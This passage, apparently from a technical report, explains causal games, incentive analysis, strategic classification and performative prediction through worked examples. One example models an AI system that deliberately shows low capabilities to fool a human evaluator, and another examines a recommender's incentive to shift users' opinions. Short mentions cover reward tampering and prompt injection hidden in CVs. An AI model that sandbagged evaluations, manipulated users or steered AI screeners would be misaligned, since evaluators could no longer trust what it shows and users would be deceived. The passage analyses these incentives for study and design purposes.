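The calculation assumes that claimants know how often the checker investigates. A claimant who believes the rate is 0.1 expects to gain 4 − 10 × 0.1 = 3 by padding, so always pads. If the true rate is 0.4, this claimant does as well on average as an honest one, and so may be slow to learn from experience that the belief is wrong.

A few such claimants do not change the totals. Suppose a quarter of claimants believe the investigation rate is 0.1 and the checker cannot tell who they are. The others then pad 20% of the time, so the overall padding rate is still 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. But if more than 40% of claimants hold the mistaken belief, the padding rate exceeds 0.4 even if everyone else is honest, and the checker does best by investigating every claim. An insurer therefore needs to know how common the mistake is, which an average of claimants'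 beliefs would not show.

Actors can also be wrong about what others believe. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives the example of a human who evaluates an AI system. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and chooses which level to display. The human sees both the true level and the display, and wants to deploy the system only if it is honest. The system gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 if not.

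The system wrongly believes that the human sees only the display and wants to deploy a weak system, and that the human shares this view. It therefore always displays low capabilities. When its capabilities really are low, the display is accurate and the human deploys the system. When they are high, the human sees the deception and refuses. The system expects an average payoff of 1 but gets 0.8, whereas honesty would have earned it 1.

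An ordinary MAID cannot represent this, because it assumes that everyone knows the true game and knows that everyone else knows it. Foxabbott and colleagues instead use a set of MAIDs, one for the real situation and others for situations that an actor might believe to be real. Each MAID includes probabilities for what every actor in it believes, so a model can represent the system's beliefs about the human's beliefs, and so on. Earlier work usually assumed that differences in belief arise when people with the same starting beliefs receive different information. The evaluation example doesn't fit that assumption, because the system assigns the real situation zero probability. Any starting beliefs it shared with the human would also have to rule that situation out, yet the human is certain of it.

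Nash equilibrium works badly here. The human can plan to act at random in the game that the system imagines, because the human is certain that this game is not real. The plan costs the human nothing, so it can be part of an equilibrium, but the system has no reason to expect it from a sensible human. Foxabbott and colleagues propose a *recursive best response*, which starts from the deepest belief and works outwards:

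1. The system thinks the human expects honest displays.
2. In the game the system imagines, the human's best response is to deploy when the display is low.
3. The system's best response to that is always to display low capabilities.
4. The real human foresees this, compares the display with the true level, and deploys only if they match.

This gives the intuitive result, but the analyst has to choose where the chain starts and how long it is.

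### Causal games

Doubling the fine changed the checker's behaviour, although the fine is not part of the checker's payoff. A MAID has no arrow for that effect. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds one by giving nodes to each decision rule and to the numbers that define each chance event and payoff. Arrows between these extra nodes show what each actor takes into account when choosing a rule. A MAID whose arrows all stand for causes is a *causal game*, and adding the extra nodes makes it a "mechanised" causal game.

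In the insurance example, one arrow runs from the fine to the claimant's rule and another from the cost of investigating to the checker's rule. The two rules also have arrows to each other, forming a loop, which is allowed here. The fine has no arrow to the checker's rule, so it affects the checker only through what claimants do. If nobody updates the checker and it keeps investigating 40% of claims, a padded claim under the doubled fine loses the claimant 4 on average (4 − 20 × 0.4 = −4), and padding stops. The surprising result about the fine therefore depends on the arrow from the claimant's rule to the checker's, and the insurer can find out whether its checker adapts to claimants in this way.

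Causal games also separate changes that actors know about from changes they don't. Suppose the insurer makes the checker investigate half of all claims. If it does so secretly, claimants keep their old rule and pad 40% of the time. If it announces the change and claimants believe it, they expect to lose 1 on average by padding, so they stop unless they find a way to game the published rule. Hammond and colleagues call the secret change a post-policy intervention because it comes after the actors have settled on their rules. They call the announced change a pre-policy intervention.

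An analyst could work out both results from a game tree by editing it or solving it again. But the tree does not show what each actor's rule depends on, so it cannot show in advance which actors will adapt. It also puts all events in a single order, so an analyst can study only changes that depend on earlier events. Some questions have no answer in a tree because an event appears in one branch but not in another.

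Questions about what would have happened need a more detailed version, the structural causal game. For example, an insurer might ask whether a claimant who padded a claim would still have done so under a fine of 20. A structural causal game puts all randomness into separate background variables, so the analyst can change the fine while keeping the claimant's luck the same. Knowing that the claimant pads 40% of the time isn't enough to answer the insurer's question, because infinitely many ways of making the choice would produce that rate, and they can give different answers in this case.

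Hammond and colleagues apply the method to a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Their model has one customer and two insurers that use pricing algorithms. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer, and switching insurers costs £38. They assume 72% of customers are willing to switch. Without the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers pay £244.

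In the model, the ban leaves customers worse off on average, although the regulator expected it to help them. One firm charges everyone £288 and the other £250, and the customer's average benefit after costs falls from £52 to about £23. With a single price, each firm does better by charging more to customers who will stay anyway than by competing for new ones. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and the benefit rises to £72. Hammond and colleagues call the model highly simplified, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show how a rule that would help customers if prices did not change can hurt them once firms respond.

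### When a system gains by changing someone

Payoffs can also give an AI system a reason to change the people around it. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable, such as a user's opinions, if it can affect its own payoff by influencing that variable. In Everitt and colleagues' formal definition, U(*X_d*) is the payoff if the variable *X* took the value that decision *d* would give it while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. The incentive exists if, for every optimal rule, the average of U(*X_d*) differs from that of the ordinary payoff U, given what the system has observed.

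A system may gain by changing a variable if the diagram has a path of arrows from the system's decision, through the variable, to the system's payoff. Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a recommender that earns its payoff from clicks. The posts it chooses influence the user's opinions, and those opinions influence clicks, so the recommender may gain by changing the user's opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. The opinions the user held beforehand are not on such a path, because the recommender cannot change the past.

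*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defined a system as having an incentive to control a variable if it would benefit from doing so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that, by this definition, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no means of doing so. Their newer definition also requires the system to have a means of controlling the variable.

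A path shows only that the incentive is possible for some set of numbers, not how strong it is. If the arrows are right, the absence of a path rules the incentive out, but a recommender without the incentive might still polarise its users as a side effect. The test also doesn't establish intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties to the reasons an agent chose its policy. Experiments are needed to find out whether real recommenders shift people's views.

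Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for *predicted* clicks, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions, but is still rewarded for choosing posts the user would like. The method fails if the prediction model is trained on users whose opinions earlier posts have changed. One way to avoid this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

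The test is also useful for the claims checker, because two objectives can share an equilibrium and still create opposite control incentives. With the payoffs in the table, the checker earns the most, 3 per claim, when everyone pads and it investigates everyone. If its choice of a long-term policy is treated as the decision, a path runs from that policy through claimants' beliefs to its payoff, and the checker would gain if claimants believed that it rarely investigates.

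Suppose the insurer also charges the checker 5 for every padded claim, whether or not the checker investigates. Investigating is still worth 5*p* − 2 more than doing nothing, so the equilibrium is the same. But the checker's best outcome is now an honest claim that it leaves alone, and it would gain if claimants believed that it often investigates. An insurer that looked only at the equilibrium would miss this difference.

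### Several equilibria

The claims game has one equilibrium, but many games have more. In Hammond and colleagues' version of the hiring example, a job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university subtracts 1 from a hard worker's payoff and 2 from a lazy worker's. If half of workers are hard-working, there are three kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody goes to university, the algorithm hires everyone, and the average worker gets 5. In another, everybody goes because the algorithm would often reject people without a degree, and the average worker gets 3.5, even though the degree doesn't distinguish hard workers from lazy ones. In the third, the average worker gets 4. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) find eight equilibria in a game of military deterrence in which each side makes one choice between two options.

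Game theorists respond by ruling out some equilibria. *Subgame perfection* excludes threats that an actor would not carry out when the time came. *Trembling-hand perfection* keeps only rules that still make sense if others occasionally make mistakes. These refinements may still leave several equilibria. When Hammond and colleagues apply trembling-hand perfection to the home insurance model, the share of customers who switch before the ban could still be 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%, but the customer's average benefit is £52 in every case. An analyst can rely on results that all the equilibria share, and should report a range for the rest. Observation can narrow the range further. In the hiring example, seeing that a worker went to university rules out the equilibrium in which nobody goes.

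### People who do not optimise

Real claimants rarely calculate 4 − 10*q*. One reply is that the models do not require exact calculation. Hammond and colleagues let the analyst specify how each actor chooses, including by settling for a rule that is good enough. If both sides in the claims game ignore possible gains of 0.5 or less, any investigation rate from 0.35 to 0.45 is stable alongside any padding rate from 0.3 to 0.5. The prediction becomes less precise but stays in the same region.

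Another approach, like the recursive best response, limits how many steps ahead people think. In the claims game, this makes behaviour swing between extremes. A claimant who assumes a rate of 0.1 always pads. A checker that expects this investigates every claim. A claimant who foresees those investigations never pads, and a checker that foresees no padding never investigates. No individual arrives at 0.4, though a population could come close if people stopped at different steps. To use this model, an insurer would need evidence of how far ahead its claimants think.

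A third possibility is that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the stakes are small. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. Suppose a claimant pads with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* is the average gain from padding, and the checker investigates with a probability given by the same formula, using its own average gain from investigating. With a fine of 10, claimants pad about 36% of the time and the checker investigates about 46% of the time. With a fine of 20, padding falls to about 20% and investigations to about 27%.

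A bigger fine leaves padding unchanged only if both sides respond perfectly. With ordinary human error, it reduces padding. Investigations fall in both models, so that prediction is safer. An insurer should not reject a higher fine based on the Nash calculation alone.

### Payoffs nobody has measured

The insurer knows its fine and could measure what an investigation costs, but it can only guess what padding is worth to a claimant who also feels guilt or fear. Small errors in these values can change the prediction considerably. If an investigation could cost from 1 to 3 and the recovery could be from 4 to 6, the predicted padding rate ranges from 17% to 75%. Vonk and colleagues point to established methods for eliciting people's preferences and to research that builds games from simulation data. They also report that causal game theory still has few practical applications. Much of the existing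 work is conceptual. For example, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists uses such as analysing systems that tamper with their own reward and defining deception.

Some conclusions don't need exact payoffs. Under Nash equilibrium, doubling the fine halves investigations no matter how much is gained from padding, as long as the original fine exceeds that gain. The path test for control incentives uses no numbers, but the arrows in the diagram must be correct. According to Everitt and colleagues, the arrows often follow from how the developer designed the system and its objective.

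A harder problem is that payoffs may change. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises causal models of several agents for assuming that one agent's decisions do not affect another's utility function. A recommender that changes a user's opinions may also change what the user wants. A mapper who holds the user's payoff constant would then judge the outcome by preferences the user no longer has. The mapper can add the user's preferences to the diagram as a variable, but must still decide whether the earlier or later preferences count as the user's interests.

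### The cost of computing

A game tree with 20 successive yes-or-no events has more than a million endpoints, and larger trees take more computation to solve. A MAID needs only one node for each event or decision. It never has to be larger than the tree and can be exponentially smaller. It can also show that one decision does not depend on another, which lets a program solve the game in parts. Trees are more natural when one branch ends immediately and another continues for many moves.

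The difficulty remains even when the diagram is compact. A checker that sees five yes-or-no facts about each claim faces 32 possible situations and can choose from more than four billion fixed rules, not counting rules that involve randomness. The mapper can reduce these numbers by grouping similar claimants or dropping facts that would not change the decision.

Extra detail may also bring no benefit. *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (2025) tested a different way of adding causal reasoning to games on 100 examples and found no gain in welfare over the standard Stackelberg solution, in which one actor commits to a choice and the other responds. This result favours starting with the two-by-two table and adding beliefs, rule nodes or further actors only when they could change the decision. It is not evidence against using causal games to work out what a new fine or pricing rule would do.

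## People who adapt to get a better decision

Lenders, universities and employers often fix a rule before people decide how to present themselves, whereas the checker and the claimant in the insurance game each chose without seeing the other's choice. For example, parents who hear that a school's admissions software counts the books in a family's home can buy books and leave them unread in the attic. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model of *strategic behaviour*, in which people change what they show or do because of how a system will respond.

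### A loan with a cutoff

In strategic classification, an institution commits to a decision rule *f*. A person with features *x*, such as a credit history, sees the rule and presents *x*′, chosen to make

value of *f*(*x*′) − cost of changing *x* to *x*′

as large as possible. The institution knows that people will do this, and wants a rule whose decisions are still right for the original *x*. Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so being accepted is worth 2 and nobody pays more than that for it.

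Suppose a loan is worth 2 to an applicant, and raising their apparent credit score costs 1 for every 20 points, perhaps in fees for accounts they don't need. Applicants will then raise their scores by up to 40 points, assuming that those who would only break even also do so. The lender wants to approve people whose unaltered score is at least 600.

| Cutoff | Lowest unaltered score approved | Cost to an applicant at 610 | Cost to an applicant at 630 |
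|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 560 | 0 | 0 |
| 620 | 580 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 640 | 600 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A cutoff of 600 lets in everyone who starts at 560 or above. Raising it to 640 solves the lender's problem, because an applicant at 590 would need effort worth 2.5, which is more than the loan is worth to them, and gives up. But honest applicants between 600 and 640, who already deserved the loan, now have to put in effort to look better than they are. For an applicant at exactly 600, that effort uses up the whole value of the loan.

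### Who pays for the defence

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the *social burden*, which they define as the minimum cost of being accepted, averaged over all qualified people. If the lender has equal numbers of qualified applicants at 610, 630 and 650, the burden is 0 with a cutoff of 600, about 0.17 at 620 and about 0.67 at 640. Milli and colleagues prove that whenever an institution becomes more accurate by allowing for strategic behaviour, the social burden rises. The proof assumes that a bigger improvement in apparent quality always costs more and that looking worse is free.

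The lender could raise the cutoff to 620 instead of 640. This would still let in some people it would rather refuse, but it would put much less of a burden on qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues recommend such a compromise for disaster relief, where people in need may find it very hard to prove their need, and false claims use up money meant for them.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the cutoff therefore increases the average cost of qualifying more for creditworthy black applicants than for creditworthy white applicants, and the gap grew with the cutoff at every price per point they tried. The study used real scores but assumed the prices, so it doesn't show what applicants actually paid.

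Raising a score can also be harder for one of two groups with identical scores. If gaining 20 points takes one group 2 units of effort instead of 1, its burden doubles. Its members can also raise their scores by only 20 points, so with a cutoff of 640, those between 600 and 620 don't get a loan they deserve.

### Gaming and improvement

The loan example assumes that a higher apparent score does nothing for an applicant's ability to repay. Paying off a debt might raise both. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define *gaming* as a response that changes the decision but not the quality the institution cares about, and *improvement* as one that raises that quality. For a rule *f* and a quality Y, they measure improvement as

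I(*f*) = E[Y after people respond to *f*] − E[Y],

where E is an average over the population. The rule encourages improvement if I(*f*) is positive.

Their example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Suppose contributors average 70 on a skill test and other applicants average 50. If contributing teaches people to program, a rule that rewards it will produce better engineers. If skilled people simply like to contribute, an applicant who scores 50 and starts contributing will still score 50 when hired. The company needs to know whether contributing improves skill, but it can't find out by measuring the correlation more precisely, because both explanations fit the same records.

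Miller and colleagues prove that the need for causal knowledge can't be avoided in general, because any procedure that always found a rule encouraging improvement could be used to work out the causal relations among the variables. People's responses to a rule are one source of that knowledge. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers an institution that doesn't know at first which features matter, and learns by watching what happens to outcomes when people change them.

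Some features are worth keeping in a decision rule even though they are only symptoms of quality. Exam marks don't cause knowledge, but a rule based on them encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to raise them. It fails if cramming raises marks more for the same effort. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) makes the general point that an institution can't encourage one kind of effort if people get a better result by shifting that effort to another kind.

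A programmer rejected by a screening model might be told to earn a master's degree or to post code on GitHub more regularly. The degree would teach the programmer something, but free tools can post code automatically every day. If many applicants use them, posting stops being a sign of skill, and a later version of the model may ignore it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) warn in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that applicants who followed the advice could then be rejected again, and recommend giving people only advice that would make them better qualified.

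"Gaming" is the institution's word, and it can be unfair. The applicant at 620 who pays to look like 640 is gaming by this definition, but only to get a loan that the lender wants to give. People making a map should record what the applicant changed and whether the decision was right before deciding whether to call it gaming.

### An experiment with phones in Kenya

Testing these ideas on real people requires knowing how hard it is for them to change their behavior. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, but had to assume how hard it was for the spammers to change. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this difficulty in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated Kenyan lending apps, which decide whom to lend to based on how people use their phones. Financial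 regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants instead.

The experiment had three parts:

1. In control weeks, participants received a flat payment while the app recorded their usual behaviour, including calls, texts and battery use.
2. In other weeks, the app paid for one behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
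3. Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned a standard rule or one designed to withstand manipulation, and either revealed the formula or kept it secret.

In the model, changing a behaviour by *d* costs ½*cd*², where *c* is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. A person who is paid *b* per action will then add *b*/*c* actions. *c* was estimated at about 0.035 for texting and 0.48 for calling, so a payment of one cent per action should produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

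A standard rule uses the weights that best predict income from people's usual behaviour. The robust rule uses the weights that will predict best *after* everyone has responded to them. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents per outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust rule reduced the amount for calls slightly, to 0.54 cents, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents. It also replaced a small reward for incoming texts with a deduction for evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

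The table shows the typical error in payments across all the characteristics the app tried to guess, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| | Formula secret | Formula revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. The robust formula, when revealed, had an error 9.3% higher than that of the standard formula when kept secret. The difference between the two revealed formulas is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495), so the evidence for the robust formula depends on the combined result.

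This is good evidence that people respond to a published formula and that an institution can partly prepare for their response. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would protect a powerful model. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and each rule used at most three behaviours so that participants could read it on a small screen. Participants were also openly invited to earn money by changing their behaviour, whereas a borrower might worry about being caught.

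Few deployers can run an experiment like this, but they can ask people to guess. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. The guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the costs of changing behaviour measured in the experiment. In simulations, a rule built on the guesses predicted income substantially better than the standard rule did, and intelligence about as well.

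### Writing for an AI reader

Job applicants change how they describe themselves when they think software is judging them. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* reports that researchers in Rotterdam and St. Gallen ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants, including online experiments and real job applications. People who expected an AI assessor tried to seem more analytical and less intuitive because they believed AI favors these traits (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). The employer's software may not favor them. A company looking for intuitive people could fail to identify them just because it announced that it uses AI.

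Many applicants now have a language model write for them, and their choice of model can affect how they are judged. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) paired eleven models that wrote cover letters with nine that judged them, using ten job descriptions and fifty candidates for each job. Letters from some models got better results regardless of how qualified the candidate was. Switching models to gain this advantage is close to pure gaming, since it does nothing for the candidate's ability to do the job. The size of the advantage differed substantially between judging models, so an employer can reduce the problem by choosing its model carefully. Because models wrote and judged all the letters, the study measures the advantage available to applicants but not how many of them use it.

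An employer could check its own tool using the design of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). That study took 2,484 CVs that people wrote before language models were in wide use, and replaced only the opening summary of each with an AI-written one. Work history, skills and education stayed the same, so any change in score must come from the summary. Some applicants go further and plant text in a CV to steer an AI reader. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) investigates this practice.

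Authors and web publishers have long adapted to software. Björkegren and colleagues note that companies spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their websites to rank higher in search results. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A publisher whose readers rely on an AI assistant has a similar motive to edit its pages so that the assistant repeats their claims. Some edits, such as adding a clear date or a direct answer near the top, would also help human readers, while others, such as repeating a product's name in every paragraph, would make the page worse for them. A mapper can therefore roughly separate improvement from gaming by checking whether an edit helps human readers, without knowing how the assistant works.

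### People who don't know the rule

The basic model assumes that everyone knows the rule. Podimata's survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), acknowledges that people rarely do. The rule may be secret or too complex to follow, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that people may also misperceive it.

In the Kenyan experiment, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded when participants knew the formula, compared with 38.5% when they didn't. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but participants who had to guess the formula do not seem to have guessed well.

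Applicants in the loan example can lose out by being wrong about the cutoff. If the cutoff is 640, an applicant at 610 who believes the cutoff is 620 spends 0.5 and is still rejected. One at 630 who believes it is 660 spends 1.5 when 0.5 would have been enough. The higher cutoff also stops working as intended if qualified applicants between 600 and 640 don't realise they need to act, because they then lose the loan they would have got under the old cutoff. Milli and colleagues suggest raising a cutoff gradually, since people take time to learn how a rule works.

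Keeping a system's decision rules secret doesn't reliably stop people from gaming them. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who spent several months studying a lending app with 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Someone with that much to gain will make the effort to work out the rules, even though ordinary borrowers don't know them.

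Publishing a formula isn't enough either if people can't use it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that people in focus groups for the Kenyan experiment struggled with decimals and complicated arithmetic. The app therefore rounded the numbers, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and added sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn.

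### People who can't afford to respond

The simplest models also assume that everyone finds it equally hard to change their behaviour. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behaviour found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill accounted for little of this difference, since people who rated their skills as advanced or better found it only 9% easier. An institution that tried to correct for unequal ability by asking about technical skill would miss most of the difference.

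When some people can raise their scores more easily than others, a good score can come from being qualified or from being good at raising scores. Milli and colleagues observe that wealthy people on social media can buy followers while others have to attract them. But this difference occasionally helps the institution. If qualified people find a behaviour easier to change than unqualified people do, the change is evidence that a person is qualified, and the robust rule in Kenya could give that behaviour more weight.

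This is another reason to split "applicants" on the map, here into those who know the rule and have the means to respond and those who lack the knowledge or the means. A rule change that looks harmless for the average applicant may help the first group while harming the second.

### Users who act together

If a system learns from people's behavior, a large enough group can change its decision rule by acting together, which a single applicant can't do. Computer scientists call this *algorithmic collective action*. The romance authors' chat groups don't quite qualify, because sharing tips helps each author exploit the existing rule and doesn't require anyone to act together.

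Suppose a music app recommends, after each song, the song that most often follows it in listeners' playlists. A hit appears in 40,000 playlists, and its most common successor follows it in 300 of them. If 301 other listeners put a little-known singer's track after the hit, the app will start recommending that track to everyone who plays the hit. Those 301 are less than 1% of the listeners with the hit in a playlist, but they can change the recommendation because the rest have spread their choices over thousands of songs.

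If only 250 join in, their effort changes nothing. Each fan therefore has reason to wait until enough others have committed, and a group with an organiser will do better than a group of the same size without one. The app's owner can also respond, for example by ignoring a sudden burst of identical edits.

Job applicants are in a weaker position than the listeners, who control both the pattern and the response that the app learns from. Applicants can all add the same phrase to their CVs, but a screening tool trained on recruiters' decisions will learn to favour the phrase only if recruiters pick the people who use it.

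How much a group can achieve also depends on the platform's power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the term *performative power* for how far a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. Their survey of predictions that change what they predict, *Performative Prediction*, connects this power to collective action. For the music app, a mapper could start by working out how many listeners would have to act together to change a recommendation, and whether they could find one another.

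## AI systems that learn from data they have influenced

Fans can change what a music app recommends because the app learns from playlists. Its recommendations also end up in those playlists, so the app learns partly from its own output even if no listener tries to influence it. *Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. Some of these predictions help make themselves true. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all follow a navigation app onto the fastest road and jam it.

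Deployers usually respond by *retraining*, which means fitting a model again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. Retraining can correct a model's errors or make them worse, depending on how strongly the model affects its data and which data its decisions prevent anyone from collecting.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem the mathematical form that most later work uses. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data that appears once a deployer puts model θ to use. For a bank that sets interest rates using θ, D(θ) describes applicants and their repayments under those rates, after some applicants have adjusted their finances to suit the model. The map therefore covers gaming a rule as a special case.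 It depends only on the current model, not on any the deployer used before.

Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the loss, a measure of model θ's error on a data point *z*.

- A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises E[ℓ(*z*; θ)] with *z* drawn from D(θ). Each candidate model faces the data that it would itself produce.
- A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if it minimises E[ℓ(*z*; θ)] over all θ with *z* drawn from D(θₛ). Every candidate faces the data that θₛ produces, and none does better than θₛ.

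A deployer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data gathered under it, because retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data such a model produces give no reason to doubt it. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because data gathered under one model do not show what would have happened under another.

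Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. At θ = 0.25 both probabilities are 75%, so the model is stable, and its average squared error is 0.1875. At θ = 1/3 the forecast is 83% and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, yet the error falls to 0.1833. The higher forecast is slightly too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds.

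A forecaster can be right on average and still have a much larger error than necessary. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event's probability depends on the forecast. The true probability is 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, but has a squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would reduce the error to 0.01.

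Low prediction error is not always good for the people whose outcomes are predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, or fitting the data as they are, from *steering*, or changing the data to make prediction easier. A bank could predict defaults very accurately by charging interest rates that nobody can repay. Some US school districts, by contrast, predict which students will fail to graduate and then help them. If extra teaching raises a student's chance of graduating from the predicted 40% to 70%, the forecast becomes less accurate because the help worked. A district that judged its model only by accuracy would count this as a failure.

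### When retraining settles

Retraining replaces the current model θ*ₜ* with the one that minimises average loss on D(θ*ₜ*). Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeating this leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / L,

where

- ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit;
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so that a large γ holds the best-fitting model firmly in place;
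- L limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. (The paper uses β for this number.)

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. Retraining settles when people respond weakly enough that each correction is smaller than the one before. Under similar assumptions, a weak response also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one.

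Retraining can fail to settle when people respond abruptly to forecasts. Suppose a navigation app forecasts congestion on a side road on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forecast is below 0.5, every driver takes the road and congestion is 1. Otherwise, nobody takes it and congestion is 0. An app that retrains on the latest day's traffic will alternate between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, because no forecast matches the congestion it produces. Abrupt responses are common because institutions act on cutoffs. For example, a school may help every student whose predicted score falls below a fixed number.

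Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by having the deployer pick at random among successive versions of a model. They prove that this mixture approaches stability however strongly the predictions affect the data, provided the learning method has "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the road example, retraining on all days so far meets this condition, but retraining on only the latest day does not. When the model is retrained on all days, its forecast approaches 0.5 and the road is jammed about half the time. That forecast is stable but useless to a driver choosing a route, which is another reason not to treat stability as a sign of quality.

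### Video quality and the platform's own influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops the requirement that a model's influence be small. The July 2026 paper instead assumes that the influence has a simple form. Its main example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The predictions follow the rule

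f(t+1) = (α f* + β f(t)) / (1 + δ).

- f(t) is the predicted watch time for a video after t rounds of retraining.
- f* is the *stable signal*, something about the video that does not depend on the model, such as its quality.
- α is the strength with which that signal affects watch time.
- β is the amount by which actual watch time rises when the prediction rises by one unit.
- δ is a penalty that the platform places on large predictions during training. With δ = 0, the platform predicts exactly the average watch time it has just observed.

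Take a video of quality 10 with α = 0.5, and start from a prediction of 0.

| Round | β = 0.8, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 129.8 | 14.9 |
| Long run | 25 | Grows without limit | 16.7 |

Predictions settle at α f* / (1 + δ − β) if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With β = 0.8, they settle at 5 / 0.2 = 25 minutes. The video's quality accounts for 5 of those minutes, and the platform's promotion of it accounts for the other 20. When β is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome. With β = −0.5, the predictions run 0, 5, 2.5, 3.75 and approach 3.3.

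The penalty stops the runaway growth at β = 1.2 but makes the model underestimate watch time. When the prediction is 16.7, visitors watch for 5 + 1.2 × 16.7 = 25 minutes. Retraining doesn't close the gap, because the penalty pulls the prediction down again each time. A platform that only ranks videos can accept this error. If α and β are the same for every video, each settled prediction is the same multiple of quality, so better videos rank higher even when promotion affects watch time much more than quality does.

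That conclusion fails if promotion helps some videos more than others. A short clip may gain a lot from a place on the home page, while people search for a documentary by name wherever the platform puts it. With α = 0.5 and no penalty, a clip with quality 6 and β = 0.8 settles at 3 / 0.2 = 15, while a documentary with quality 10 and β = 0.2 settles at 5 / 0.8 = 6.25. Retraining therefore converges on the wrong order. Any penalty above 0.7 would restore the right order but make the predictions far too low, and the platform could not work out that figure without estimating β separately for different kinds of video.

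The stable signal is whatever affects watch time independently of the model. This could include a misleading title, so the signal need not be anything viewers would call quality.

### Patrols that produce their own records

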